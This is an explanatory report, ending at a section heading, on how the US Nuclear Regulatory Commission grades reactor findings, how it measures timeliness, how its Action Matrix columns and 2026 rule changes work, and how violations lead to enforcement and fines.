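The 17 were potentially greater-than-Green findings that had entered the SDP since the start of 2018, according to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*. The reviewers left out several findings that the NRC settled near the end of 2022, all of them on time, which makes the agency look slower than it was. The NRC settled nine findings in 2022, three of them late, so the reviewers left out at most six. If the list was otherwise complete, adding all six would make 11 of 23 findings late, or 48%.

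The yearly reports for 2020 to 2022 account for eight late findings. If the reviewers included all eight, the other three date from 2018 or 2019. The NRC was still reporting its 90-day measure to Congress at the end of 2018, so the reviewers probably judged some of the older cases against a limit that did not exist when staff were working on them.

Between 2018 and 2022, about half of these cases appear to have taken more than 255 days, with most of the improvement coming at the end of that period. The 65% figure is a useful description of the cases the reviewers studied but a poor estimate of the chance that a new finding will be late.

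### Why cases run late

The reviewers listed five causes that contributed to the delays: the time needed to define the performance deficiency, investigations outside the SDP, issues of a kind the NRC had never graded before, disagreement over how to read the flowcharts, and the time needed to review information from licensees. They found no single cause that all the late cases shared.

The NRC cannot grade a finding until it identifies the deficiency, meaning what the licensee did wrong. In the Browns Ferry case that the NRC settled in May 2023, staff asked early for key evidence about the cause of the problem, but the licensee was slow to provide it, so inspectors could not identify a suitable deficiency in time. Inspectors at V.C. Summer also struggled to define the deficiency, and unforeseen circumstances kept several temporary senior resident inspectors from doing the necessary review.

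Some of this delay is avoidable, because NRC staff do not have to wait for a licensee's full root-cause analysis, which can take months. But they need enough facts to choose between explanations, since the choice could change the exposure time and the color.

Disagreement among NRC staff delayed the Point Beach finding, which concerned the packaging of radioactive material for transport. Staff read the flowchart for such cases differently and disagreed about how serious the finding was. They also knew that their answer would affect a similar case still in progress, which gave them more reason to debate it thoroughly. The NRC later rewrote the guidance on incorrect packaging and changed how the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel passes disputes to senior managers. Long internal discussions also delayed one of the three late findings in 2020.

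Point Beach shows how a flowchart can fail to give a quick answer. If its wording is ambiguous, staff have to agree on what it means before they can get any answer, and their choice may bind the agency in later cases. With an uncertain risk estimate, by contrast, analysts can test different assumptions and see how much the result changes.

At FitzPatrick, NRC staff and the licensee discussed the deficiency and then the risk assessment at length. The licensee set out its objections in a public letter on 26 February 2021, and the NRC issued its final decision 53 days later, on 20 April, so most of the delay came before the formal reply. The licensee later contested the result, and the NRC revised its description of the violations and the deficiency but kept the White finding.

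**Investigations and other reviews.** The NRC's Office of Investigations looks into suspected wrongdoing, such as deliberate violations or falsified records. The staff may have to stop grading a finding during an investigation, because the outcome could change both the facts and the enforcement action. Reviews by other NRC offices, outside the ROP, were the main cause of delay in two of the three late findings in 2020. The staff who run the ROP have little control over how long these investigations and reviews take.

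Some findings raise a new kind of issue. *NEI Comments on Significance Determination Process Timeliness* (Riti, 2022), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), gives computer security as an example. Staff grading the first finding of its kind have no earlier decisions to compare it with, and they know that licensees will cite their decision in future cases.

Riti's letter also records that 6 of the 11 late findings in the review concerned emergency preparedness, radiation safety or security. The regions could already use Inspection Finding Review Boards for these subjects, but they did not have to. The NRC and NEI thought the boards would have helped. This is plausible, but neither compared similar cases with and without a board.

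The yearly reports give a specific cause for seven of the 11 late findings from 2020 to 2023. Three of those seven (Browns Ferry in 2023, V.C. Summer and FitzPatrick) were late partly because the deficiency was hard to define. The old 90-day measure would have left out much of the time spent defining it.

### Speed against accuracy

The NRC expects staff to keep to the timetable even when a licensee offers more information. In one preliminary letter, it promised a final decision within 90 days and told the licensee that neither discussion nor written evidence should affect the timing.

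NEI disagrees with this emphasis. Riti argued that timeliness matters but the NRC must not sacrifice accuracy for it, and doubted that the NRC had a timeliness problem. In its own review of findings from the same period, NEI found at least three cases in which the NRC proposed a greater-than-Green result and then settled on a lower one after considering licensees' technical work or other information. NEI also found no immediate safety concern in the cases it examined, because licensees had quickly made interim repairs or taken other precautions.

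The NRC's figures support the claim that preliminary results often change. Of the potentially greater-than-Green findings it settled, one of three ended greater-than-Green in 2021, seven of nine in 2022, and 14 of 17 in 2023, for a total of 22 of 29. The other seven, about one in four, ended lower than the NRC had first thought possible, so a rule that made every preliminary result final would often be wrong.

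This is a strong argument for giving licensees a chance to reply, for which the timetable already allows 90 days, but a weaker one for exceeding 255 days. To show that more time improved accuracy, NEI would need cases in which important evidence arrived after the limit and changed the color. Riti did not name the three cases or say whether they were late.

The 2021 results cover only three cases, so each can be checked. FitzPatrick was late and stayed White. It was the only greater-than-Green finding that year, so the other two cases, Point Beach, which was late, and a third that was on time, must have ended lower. One downgrade therefore happened within the time limit. The extra time at Point Beach may well have prevented a mistake, but the main delay came from an argument about the NRC's own flowchart, and clearer guidance might have produced the same answer sooner.

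As the NRC became more punctual, the share of findings that ended lower than the preliminary decision also fell, from 4 of 12 in 2021–2022 to 3 of 17 in 2023. This could mean that the preliminary decisions were better, or that licensees' evidence had less influence. The numbers are too small to tell, and the change could easily be due to chance.

The NRC separately audits the quality of its findings each year, checking whether an outsider could follow the records and conclude that the color was reasonable. It found no discrepancies in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The 2021 and 2022 audits covered only findings that ended greater-than-Green, so they left out cases in which the NRC had changed its mind and settled on a lower result. The 2023 audit covered all 17 findings. The audit tests only whether a decision is defensible, and two colors can both be defensible when a case is close to a threshold.

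NEI's point about interim measures is probably right for most cases, since licensees have to repair important equipment whether or not the NRC has settled a color. But the evidence comes from the industry's review of its own cases, and delay can still do harm after the equipment is repaired. The maintenance program that missed the generator's relay may have missed other parts too. A greater-than-Green color leads the NRC to inspect how the licensee has dealt with the causes, and that inspection starts later if the color is late.

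Speed and accuracy conflict most directly when a licensee has relevant evidence that is not ready. They conflict less in the other causes of delay, because agreeing on the deficiency earlier, clarifying a flowchart or replacing an absent inspector would save time without excluding evidence. At Browns Ferry, getting the licensee's evidence sooner would have improved both speed and accuracy.

### Proposals to change the clock

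NRC staff presented nine ideas at a public meeting on 28 September 2022, and Riti replied for NEI in November. The review ended that December with five recommendations.

| Staff proposal | NEI's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the clock during an investigation by the Office of Investigations | Agreed, and asked the NRC to consider more grounds for pausing | Adopted in 2023 for any regulatory reason outside the ROP |
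| Extend the limit to 280 days | Said that measures should have a sound basis | Not recommended; the limit stayed at 255 days |
| Require review boards for every cornerstone | Agreed | Adopted in December 2023 |
| Cover timing more fully on board and panel forms | Agreed | Partly done in 2023, with the rest due in 2024 |
| Flag cases at risk of delay in the internal tracking tool | Agreed | Done in 2022 |
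| Use the "greater-than-Green" label to keep cases moving | Disagreed that it would save time | Not recommended |
| Reinforce the use of the best available information | Agreed that relevant information matters, and stressed that complex cases may need more | Recommended, with guidance due in 2024 |
| Stress that a deficiency needs no root-cause analysis | Agreed | Not a separate recommendation |
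| Update the guidance and separate interim goals from the official measure | Agreed | Not a separate recommendation |

The proposed 280-day goal was the sum of two existing goals: 120 days to reach the exit meeting and 160 days for the enforcement work that follows. It would have made the NRC's targets consistent with each other, but it would not have sped up any case, including one as long as Columbia's.

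NEI wanted to go further and start the clock only when the NRC issues the performance deficiency, but the NRC kept the identification date as the starting point. Riti argued that the time needed to issue a deficiency varies with how the problem was found, and that analysts waste effort when they estimate risk before the deficiency is clear. Both points are reasonable, and the identification date can be hard to determine. But a later start would leave out the stage that has caused much of the known delay. At Browns Ferry, it would have excluded the time the NRC spent waiting for the licensee's own evidence.

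NEI also suggested that the NRC consider measuring only the findings that its staff had expected to finish on time. That would measure how well the staff predict delays. If they correctly forecast that a case would take two years, it would no longer count as late, and the published results would improve without the process getting any faster. The NRC did not adopt this suggestion either.

Pausing the count during an investigation is better justified, because the staff who grade findings cannot speed up the investigation. The pause, in use since July 2023, makes the measure a fairer test of their work, but it also means the measure can understate how long a case lasts. If a finding takes 330 days and an investigation holds it up for 100 of them, the NRC counts 230 days and treats it as on time. The Green ratings for 2024 and 2025 could therefore include findings that took well over 255 calendar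 days.

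## What does a color make the NRC do next?

Once a color is final, the NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee the plant. The table has five columns, and each pairs a level of performance with a set of NRC responses. A plant moves to a higher-numbered column as its results get worse. The current rules are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, which the agency issued on 14 May 2026.

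The NRC uses the term "input" for each finding or performance indicator that counts toward a column. When one fault produces both a finding and an indicator, the NRC normally counts them as one input.

### The five columns

| Column | What puts a plant there | Extra inspection | Who meets the licensee | Other NRC action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | None | No special meeting | None |
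| 2. Regulatory response | Any number of other White inputs | First level | Branch chief or division director | None |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input | Second level | Head of the regional office | Possible meeting with the commissioners after three years |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Third level | Executive director for operations | Confirmatory action letter; possible order |
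| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC's judgment that it can no longer rely on the licensee | Set by a separate process for shut-down plants | Executive director and commissioners | Shutdown order |

In the invented generator case, the two days of repair time would determine whether the plant went to Column 2 or Column 3. In either column, the plant keeps running, and the only regulatory action the matrix provides for is extra inspection. Any penalty for the underlying violation comes through a separate process.

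In Column 4, the NRC expects the licensee to write an improvement plan, have outsiders assess its safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that affect how seriously staff take safety), and meet the commissioners, normally within six months. After the inspection, the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records the steps the licensee has agreed to take. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors have checked those steps, even if the NRC has already closed every finding.

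The NRC says real improvement at such a plant typically takes "longer than several quarters". The regional office can continue some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 more hours of inspection, for up to two years after the original findings close. The NRC must also consider stronger measures, such as a formal demand for information or a shutdown order, but only the letter is mandatory, so even a Red finding does not automatically stop a reactor.

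The NRC places a plant in Column 5 when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the licensee can or will protect public health and safety, regardless of the count of colors. Examples include several serious violations, a loss of confidence that the plant still matches its approved design, and a pattern of managers failing to fix significant problems. The NRC must then order the plant to shut down. It expects a plant to go through Column 4 and the third-level inspection before reaching Column 5, but does not require this.

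No reactor was in Column 5 in 2024 or 2025. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) also reports that only two plants had moved to Column 3 since 2016 and that the rest had performed at the level of Columns 1 and 2, which implies that no plant entered Column 5 in those years. The earlier record is less clear. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists each reactor's average column from late 2000 to 2023. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had the worst average, 2.28, so it must have spent time in Column 3 or higher. But the averages don't show whether any reactor was briefly in Column 5.

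Column 5 could be empty even if a plant had performed badly enough to belong there. The NRC has a separate process for plants that are shut down with serious performance problems. A licensee can voluntarily shut down its plant and enter that process without the NRC declaring the plant's performance unacceptable. The NRC then reviews every quarter whether the plant belongs in Column 5.

### When a finding starts and stops counting

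A finding enters the matrix once the NRC has settled its final color and told the licensee. The NRC then backdates the finding to the first day of the quarter that contains its start date. The start date is usually the date of the exit meeting where inspectors presented the problem as an apparent violation, but for problems in the resident inspectors' quarterly reports, it is normally the last day of the quarter.

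In the generator example, the exit meeting was on 29 June and the final letter on 11 November. The finding would count from 1 April, 224 days before the letter.

Backdating affects which findings overlap. Suppose the NRC closes a plant's Yellow finding in February. In March, inspectors present a second problem, and in June the NRC grades it Yellow. Both findings count for the first quarter, so the plant enters Column 4, even though the first finding closed months before the second had a color. A plant therefore can't escape a higher column just because the NRC was slow to grade a finding. But backdating doesn't make the NRC's extra inspections start any sooner. The generator's owner would officially have been in a higher column since April, but the NRC would not have begun the extra inspection that the column requires.

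Regional offices review every plant each quarter. They have five weeks to finish after the end of the first and third quarters, seven weeks after the second, and eight weeks after the end of the year. Licensees send their indicator data about 21 days after each quarter. If a review turns up a new White, Yellow or Red input, the region normally sends a follow-up letter within two weeks. Every plant also gets an annual assessment letter within ten weeks of the end of the year.

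The region should announce the effect of a newly settled finding in the final letter on the color, or in a follow-up letter within two weeks, without having to wait for the quarterly review. It can skip the follow-up letter if a regular assessment letter is due within four weeks. In 2023 the NRC issued 14 follow-up letters and 72 annual letters, all on time. Moving a plant to its new column therefore adds at most a few weeks to the lag.

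Leaving the column can take much longer. A finding counts, even during an appeal, until the licensee has met every objective of the supplemental inspection, however long that takes. If a White indicator returns to Green before the inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute White finding so that the plant can't avoid inspection just because old events have dropped out of the calculation.

Until May 2023, a finding also had to stay in the matrix for at least four quarters, even if the licensee dealt with it sooner. Ending that minimum gave licensees a reason to act quickly and made the columns a better guide to current performance. It also reduced the chance that two findings from the same year would be in the matrix at the same time.

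### The three levels of supplemental inspection

A supplemental inspection examines whether the licensee has understood and dealt with the causes of a problem. The NRC numbers the three procedures 95001, 95002 and 95003, for Columns 2, 3 and 4:

- **95001** reviews the licensee's own analysis of the causes and its corrective actions.
- **95002** also includes an independent NRC assessment of how far the problem extends. In the generator case, inspectors would look for other overdue parts. They also consider whether a weak safety culture contributed.
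- **95003** examines the breadth and depth of the plant's problems, and the NRC assesses its safety culture directly or validates an outside assessment.

If the licensee does not meet all the objectives, the findings stay open and the NRC schedules another inspection.

The NRC aims to hold the exit meeting for a supplemental inspection within 180 days of the licensee saying it is ready. It completed 13 of these inspections in 2023, and none was late. Aird's summaries for 2024 and 2025 imply that at most one was late in each year.

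The NRC does much better on this measure than on grading findings, but the measure is also easier to meet because it leaves out the time the licensee takes to get ready. Before it tells the NRC it is ready, the licensee has to analyze the causes and plan its repairs and other changes. Under the rules, supplemental inspections should be timely, but the licensee has no deadline for declaring itself ready.

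Suppose the generator's owner declares itself ready on 1 May, 171 days after the final letter. The NRC could hold the exit meeting as late as 28 October and still be on time:

255 days to settle the color + 171 days for the licensee to prepare + 180 days for the NRC = 606 days

The case would last about 20 months from the identification date, and the NRC would meet both of its goals. If the licensee took a year to prepare, the case would last 800 days, and the NRC would still be on time.

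It makes sense to wait, because inspectors who arrive before the licensee has finished its analysis will have little to review and may have to come back. The licensee also has reasons not to wait too long, since its plant stays in the higher column and a second Yellow finding would put it in Column 4. But a licensee that is unsure of its analysis may prefer to take a few more months rather than risk failing the inspection. The published measure can't show how often this happens, but it could if the NRC also reported the time from the final letter to the licensee's declaration of readiness.

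In the most serious cases, when a plant enters Column 4, the NRC's regional office should consider inspecting in phases and checking some important areas before the licensee finishes its own evaluation. This gives senior managers early evidence about whether the plant can safely keep running.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2025, NRC staff proposed several changes to these rules in SECY-25-0045, the paper that reported the two moves to Column 3. The commissioners approved the recommendations on 26 January 2026, according to a memorandum from their secretary, Carrie Safford. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that two of the five approved the whole package and three voted against parts of it. The changes entered the manual in May.

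The earlier edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, from October 2024, shows how much the same results now count for:

| Results at a plant | Column under the 2024 rules | Column under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| One White finding that the licensee identified | 2 | 1 |
| Three White inputs at once in one group of cornerstones, such as reactor safety | 3 | 2 |
| A Yellow input open for more than five quarters, together with a White | 4 | 3 |
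| Two Yellow inputs or one Red | 4 | 4 |

When a licensee identifies a White finding itself, the NRC still checks how the licensee dealt with it, but does so during routine inspection and with less effort than a 95001 inspection. NRC staff wanted to reward licensees for finding faults before an emergency exposed them. They estimated that licensees had identified about 20% of White findings from 2015 to 2024, though past reports did not always make clear who had identified a finding.

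The incentive is sensible, because a licensee has many more people looking for faults than the NRC does. But licensees must already find and correct faults, and the staff acknowledged that several White findings in a short time can be a sign of decline even if the licensee found them all. The staff also expected disputes over who deserved credit for a discovery, and the commissioners told them to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly. Separately, the staff were planning to broaden the definition of "licensee-identified" to include problems that plant workers find by asking good questions, so the share could rise above 20%.

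Several White findings together no longer trigger a Column 3 response. The staff argued that each one represents a low risk and should get a proportionate response, and that a 95001 inspection can already expand to cover several findings. No plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015.

That record is reassuring about safety, but it weakens the argument that the change saves effort. If the old rule sent no plant to Column 3 in a decade, it caused none of the larger inspections that the staff hoped to avoid. The change also doesn't account for the width of the White band. Three White findings that each raised the core damage frequency by 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year would together add about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, if the faults did not interact. A single finding of that size would be Yellow, but a plant with the three White findings now stays in Column 2.

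The staff answered that the NRC can deviate from the matrix when a plant needs more oversight. A regional office has to request the deviation, and the executive director for operations has to approve it. This is a useful safeguard, but it relies on managers' case-by-case judgment, which the ROP was meant to reduce. It also requires an extra decision where the old rule would have applied automatically.

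**Problems that stay open too long.** The new edition of the rules drops one route into Column 4, the "repetitive degraded cornerstone". Under the 2024 rules, this moved a plant to Column 4 if certain combinations of findings lasted more than five quarters. The column keeps its old name, and one leftover instruction still refers to the sixth quarter. In their paper, the staff described the entry rules for Column 4 as unchanged, but the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) confirms that the agency revised the entry rules for Columns 2, 3 and 4.

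This was the matrix's only rule that moved a plant to a higher column for leaving problems open too long. Its removal matters for the lag because the licensee decides when it is ready for inspection. Under the old rules, a licensee with one Yellow and one White finding had about 15 months to close at least one of them before its plant moved to Column 4. Now the plant can stay in Column 3 indefinitely, and the next step with a set time is a possible meeting with the commissioners after three years. Similarly, White findings no longer accumulate, so an old one doesn't bring a plant in Column 2 closer to Column 3.

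**Early warnings.** The commissioners also simplified the search for cross-cutting issues. Inspectors now sort the causes of findings into three broad areas instead of 23 narrower categories. The NRC identifies a "theme" if a plant has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or at least 12 that involve spotting and fixing problems. A theme that appears in three consecutive assessment letters becomes a cross-cutting issue.

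The broader areas should reduce the time spent arguing about labels, but the thresholds are high. The 443 Green findings from 2023 average about eight per site across all causes, and the new threshold for recording findings should reduce that number. An NRC review of safety culture found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, so themes are a warning worth keeping. The commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective test.

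### Are plants safer, or does the process rarely escalate?

In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued its 2025 assessments of the country's 95 operating reactors. Ninety were in Column 1, five were in Column 2, and none were in a higher column. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists the five as Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee. A year earlier, the NRC (2025) had put 85 of 94 reactors in Column 1 and nine in Column 2.

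One explanation is that plants have become safer. The average column was about 1.10 for 2024 and 1.05 for 2025, compared with Beyond Nuclear's average of 1.22 for 2000–2023. This fits the long fall in scrams, accident precursors and serious findings.

But the 2025 figures make the year look somewhat better than it was. They show each plant's status at year-end, so the 90 include Waterford in Louisiana, which had problems to resolve during the year. Since 2023, a plant that deals quickly with a White finding can return to Column 1 without the year-end figures showing that it had left. The figures also leave out findings that the NRC has not finished grading. The NRC could have been within its 255-day goal on 31 December and still not have assigned a color to a fault identified after 20 April 2025. The 95 also include Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted.

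The other explanation is that the process rarely moves a plant as far as Column 3. Between 2015 and 2024, the NRC issued 84 findings worse than Green, but only two plants moved to Column 3 after 2016. Most White findings led only to one extra inspection. None of the 84 came from the routine engineering inspections. About 65% became apparent on their own or came from follow-up of events and known problems, and the rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. The columns are therefore a poor guide to design faults that have not yet caused a failure.

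The NRC often takes the first step, which is to move a reactor out of Column 1. Of the 106 reactors in Beyond Nuclear's table, only LaSalle 1 in Illinois and Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which had just started up, have an average column of exactly 1.00. The other 104 must have left Column 1 at least once. Eleven have averages above 1.5, and several of those must have spent long periods in Column 3 or 4.

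Both explanations are partly right. The fall in actual events is better evidence of safety than the columns, which also depend on what inspectors find and how the NRC counts it. The NRC regularly moves plants to Column 2 but now very rarely moves them further. The 2026 rules will make further moves rarer still and put more plants in Column 1. If about one in five White findings stops counting because the licensee identified it, the 2026 figures could be better than those for 2025 without any change in how well the plants are run.

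## How does a violation lead to a penalty?

The Action Matrix determines how closely the NRC inspects a plant, but none of its columns carries a fine. Fines come from the NRC's enforcement program, which handles rule violations. Many cases go through both, because the same fault can be a finding and a violation.

In its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) defines a violation as a failure to comply with a legally binding requirement, such as a regulation, a license condition or an order. A finding can also rest on a standard the licensee set for itself. Suppose the relay in the invented generator case was overdue only under the plant's own schedule, and no binding requirement covered it. The NRC could still grade the finding Yellow and inspect the plant more closely, but it would have no violation to cite.

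Such cases are probably uncommon among serious equipment faults, because federal rules on maintenance and repairs are broad. At Hope Creek, for example, water got into the lubricating oil of a backup diesel generator. According to the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*, the agency cited the licensee under a general rule that requires plants to correct problems promptly.

### What a color means for the violation

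The NRC normally records a violation tied to a Green finding as a "non-cited violation", without issuing a formal notice. The licensee must enter the problem in its corrective action program and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* counts 362 non-cited violations at reactors in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The NRC formally cited only two violations of similarly low importance that fiscal year.

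The NRC issues a notice of violation for a violation tied to a White, Yellow or Red finding. The licensee normally has to reply in writing, explaining the cause, its corrective actions and when it will fully comply. The agency classes these notices as escalated enforcement, its term for action on more serious violations.

Even a Red finding does not normally lead to a fine. The color depends on the risk, but the NRC considers a fine only if the violation had actual consequences, such as a radiation exposure above the legal limit, core damage or the loss of a significant safety barrier. The generator in the example failed in a test, so its owner would face a notice and more inspection but probably no fine. If the same neglected relay had made the generator fail during a real loss of outside power, and the core had been damaged, the NRC could have fined the owner, so fines for equipment faults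 depend partly on luck.

### Severity levels

Some violations go through a separate process that the NRC calls traditional enforcement. The agency gives each one a severity level and may propose a fine. At power reactors, this process mainly covers:

- violations with actual consequences for safety or security;
- violations that could hinder the NRC's oversight, such as giving it false or incomplete information;
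- willful violations, which include careless disregard for a rule as well as deliberate breaches;
- violations that have no associated finding.

| Severity level | Actual or possible consequences | Example involving safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | It failed when the plant needed it in a serious event |
| II | Significant | It could not have done its job in a serious event, for an extended period |
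| III | Moderate | It could not have done its job in a serious event, for a relatively short period |
| IV | Little or none, but more than minor | – |

Levels I to III count as escalated enforcement. The policy gives examples for 15 kinds of activity, but NRC staff still have to use judgment, and they can raise the level if someone acted willfully.

One event can lead to both a color and a severity level. Suppose a supervisor at the generator's plant had signed a record saying that mechanics replaced the relay, knowing they had not. The NRC would have assigned a color to the missed replacement and a severity level to the false record.

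Level III cases often concern people's conduct. In 2024 the NRC cited the licensee of the Hatch plant in Georgia after a senior technician falsified radiation survey records. In 2025 it cited Arkansas Nuclear One because a licensed operator had repeatedly visited non-work websites while on watch in the control room.

The NRC revised its enforcement policy in February 2026, more than five years after it asked for public comments on the revisions in December 2020. The commissioners approved them in November 2025, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies. The NRC (2026) rewrote several of the severity examples, including those for licensed reactor operators, and removed the verbal descriptions of the colors. Its summary of the revision lists no change to how staff calculate fines.

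### From apparent violation to hearing

A case can start with an inspection, an investigation, a report from the licensee or an allegation that the NRC confirms. Until the NRC reaches a decision, it calls the problem an "apparent violation". If the staff suspect someone willfully broke a rule or punished a worker for raising a safety concern, the NRC's Office of Investigations may look into it. The office employs federal criminal investigators, and the Justice Department can prosecute the most serious cases.

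An enforcement panel of NRC staff considers whether the case seems to warrant escalated action. If it does, the NRC normally lets the licensee attend a "predecisional enforcement conference", reply in writing, or do both. At the conference, the two sides discuss what happened, why, and what the licensee has done about it. For a colored finding, the regulatory conference usually replaces this one. The NRC also offers mediation in some cases.

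The NRC then decides whether to issue a notice, and whether to propose a fine with it. The regional offices normally issue both, under the supervision of the Office of Enforcement. The staff must notify the commissioners in writing of every fine or order, and must consult them before acting on a Level I violation or fining a licensee for each day that a violation continued.

The licensee can pay a proposed fine or dispute it. If the NRC rejects the licensee's argument, it issues an order imposing the fine, and the licensee can then request a hearing. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists only one such order, and no enforcement action led to a hearing that year. Licensees disputed five violations in 2024, all of low importance, and the NRC withdrew none of them.

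### How the NRC calculates a fine

The NRC can fine a licensee up to $372,240 per violation per day. The limit was $362,814 until the NRC raised it in January 2025. The NRC kept the limit unchanged for 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), a summary of the rule.

Staff start from a base amount. In the August 2025 edition of the policy, the base for a power reactor is $360,000 at Level I, 80% of that at Level II and 50% at Level III. The NRC sets the Level I figure by rounding the legal maximum down to the nearest $10,000. The table did not yet reflect the 2025 increase in the maximum, which would raise the Level I base to $370,000.

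Unless staff use their discretion, the fine is zero, the base amount or twice the base amount. The result depends mainly on whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the violation and whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. For the falsified relay record, if the NRC classed it as Level III, the possible fines would be:

| Credit for finding the false record? | Prompt and thorough correction? | Fine |
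|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | $180,000 |
| No | Yes | $180,000 |
| No | No | $360,000 |

The licensee could still get credit if an NRC inspector found the false record, provided the licensee could not reasonably have found the problem sooner. The rule is more lenient for a Level III violation that was not willful if the licensee has had no other escalated action in the past two years or the last two inspections, whichever period is longer. Staff then consider only how well the licensee corrected the problem, and the fine is either zero or $180,000.

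Doubling the fine has much less effect at the higher levels, because the policy caps the fine for a single violation at the legal daily maximum. Twice the Level I base of $360,000 would be $720,000, but the cap is $372,240. A licensee that gets no credit for finding a Level I violation therefore saves at most $12,240 by correcting it well, unless the NRC also charges for additional days. The financial incentive is much stronger for a licensee that gets the credit, because a good correction normally reduces its fine from $360,000 to zero.

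The NRC can fine a licensee for each day a violation continues if the violation is at least Level III and the licensee knew about it and had a clear opportunity to correct it, but failed to. Thirty days of fines at the maximum would total about $11.2 million. The NRC's fine over corrosion at Davis-Besse was also in the millions of dollars. Daily fines are discretionary, and staff can set them below the maximum.

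Staff can also waive the fine for some old mistakes in engineering, design or installation. This gives licensees a reason to look for faults that may have been hidden for years.

For most violations, the fine is small compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant. The NRC does not want a fine to put a licensee out of business or leave it unable to operate safely, and it uses orders when it wants to stop an activity. An ordinary fine mainly serves to show publicly that the NRC considers the violation serious and to reward licensees for finding and correcting their own mistakes, and it deters less if it comes late.

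### Time goals and results

The NRC aims to complete every escalated case within 160 days, or within 330 days if there was an investigation. These goals apply to reactors, hospitals, industrial companies and other users of radioactive material.

The 160-day period starts at the inspection exit meeting. The 330-day period normally starts when the Office of Investigations sends its report to the enforcement staff, but it starts later if the NRC is still waiting for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, or for a Labor Department decision that the case depends on.

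These starting points make the goals easier to meet than the 255-day goal for colors, which counts from the identification date. If a White finding took 200 days to reach the exit meeting and another 100 days to reach a final notice, the NRC would miss its goal for the color but meet its goal for the enforcement action.

| Year | Cases without an investigation | Average days | Cases with an investigation | Average days |
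|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 101 | 9 | 238 |
| 2021 | 23 | 105 | 16 | 174 |
| 2022 | 39 | 112 | 13 | 278 |
| 2023 | 51 | 101 | 5 | 246 |
| 2024 | 51 | 101 | 10 | 229 |

All 61 cases in 2024 met their goals. The ten with investigations took between 147 and 296 days. The NRC attributes much of these results to a shorter panel procedure it introduced in 2016 for simpler traditional enforcement cases. Since 2020, senior managers have also stepped in early when a case looks likely to run late. In July 2026, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) added a "graded approach" meant to make panels more efficient.

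The averages are at best a rough guide to reactor cases, because about three-quarters of the escalated actions in 2024 concerned users of radioactive material outside power plants, and those cases do not need a reactor risk analysis. The NRC does not publish a separate average for reactors in its annual report.

### What an investigation adds

In 2024 the enforcement stage took 128 days longer on average in cases with an investigation. The investigation comes before that stage and adds more time. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 says the office closed 62 investigations, 44 of them about reactors. It finished all of them within 12 months, and its standard is 90%.

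The NRC could therefore meet its goals in a case that lasted almost two years:

365 days for the investigation + 330 days for enforcement = 695 days

If the enforcement stage took its 2024 average, the total would be 594 days. A case without an investigation would last 221 days if it took 120 days to reach the exit meeting and the average 101 days after that. Neither NRC goal covers the time the Justice Department spends deciding whether to prosecute. If that took six months, the 695-day case would last about 29 months.

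The NRC also pauses its 255-day count during investigations, so a finding can meet both the color goal and the enforcement goal with the months investigators spent on it left out of both.

Most investigations do not confirm willful wrongdoing. In 2024 the Office of Investigations confirmed it in nine cases and failed to confirm it in 41. A mistaken suspicion can therefore add months to a case about an ordinary violation. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the NRC relies on licensees to keep honest records and cannot know in advance which suspicions are correct. The delay need not leave a hazard in place, because investigators promptly report potentially significant safety problems to the NRC's technical staff.

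### Settlements and confirmatory orders

In mediation, a neutral person with no power to decide the case helps the NRC and the licensee reach an agreement. The NRC can offer it in cases of suspected wrongdoing and in other traditional enforcement cases that could lead to a fine, but not for colored findings. It can make the offer before the enforcement conference, after issuing the notice and proposed fine, or after imposing the fine. Either side can withdraw at any time.

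The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally puts the agreed terms in a confirmatory order, which is public and legally binding. In 2025 the agency used such an order to settle a case at Quad Cities in Illinois. The case involved six apparent violations after someone put a reactor vessel valve in the wrong position. The licensee agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions, and the NRC agreed not to cite the violations or propose a fine.

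The Office of Investigations almost certainly describes the same case, though it doesn't name the plant. Its investigators concluded that a senior reactor operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate records and that another operator had carelessly skipped steps in a procedure. A technician had also failed to check and decontaminate exposed workers properly. The NRC separately issued notices to two former operators.

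At Quad Cities, the NRC issued the order 28 days after mediation ended. In two 2024 settlements, the same step took 62 days for Mistras, a contractor accused of falsifying calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants, and 99 days for Curium, a medical isotope company. These figures cover only the last step, after any investigation and the preparations for mediation.

The NRC says that settlements usually produce broader improvements than ordinary enforcement, which aims to restore compliance. Settling seems worthwhile when the alternative is a fine of $180,000. But in a settlement the NRC never formally decides whether the violations occurred, so other licensees learn less about how it would apply the rules to a similar case.

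### How many reactor cases end in a penalty?

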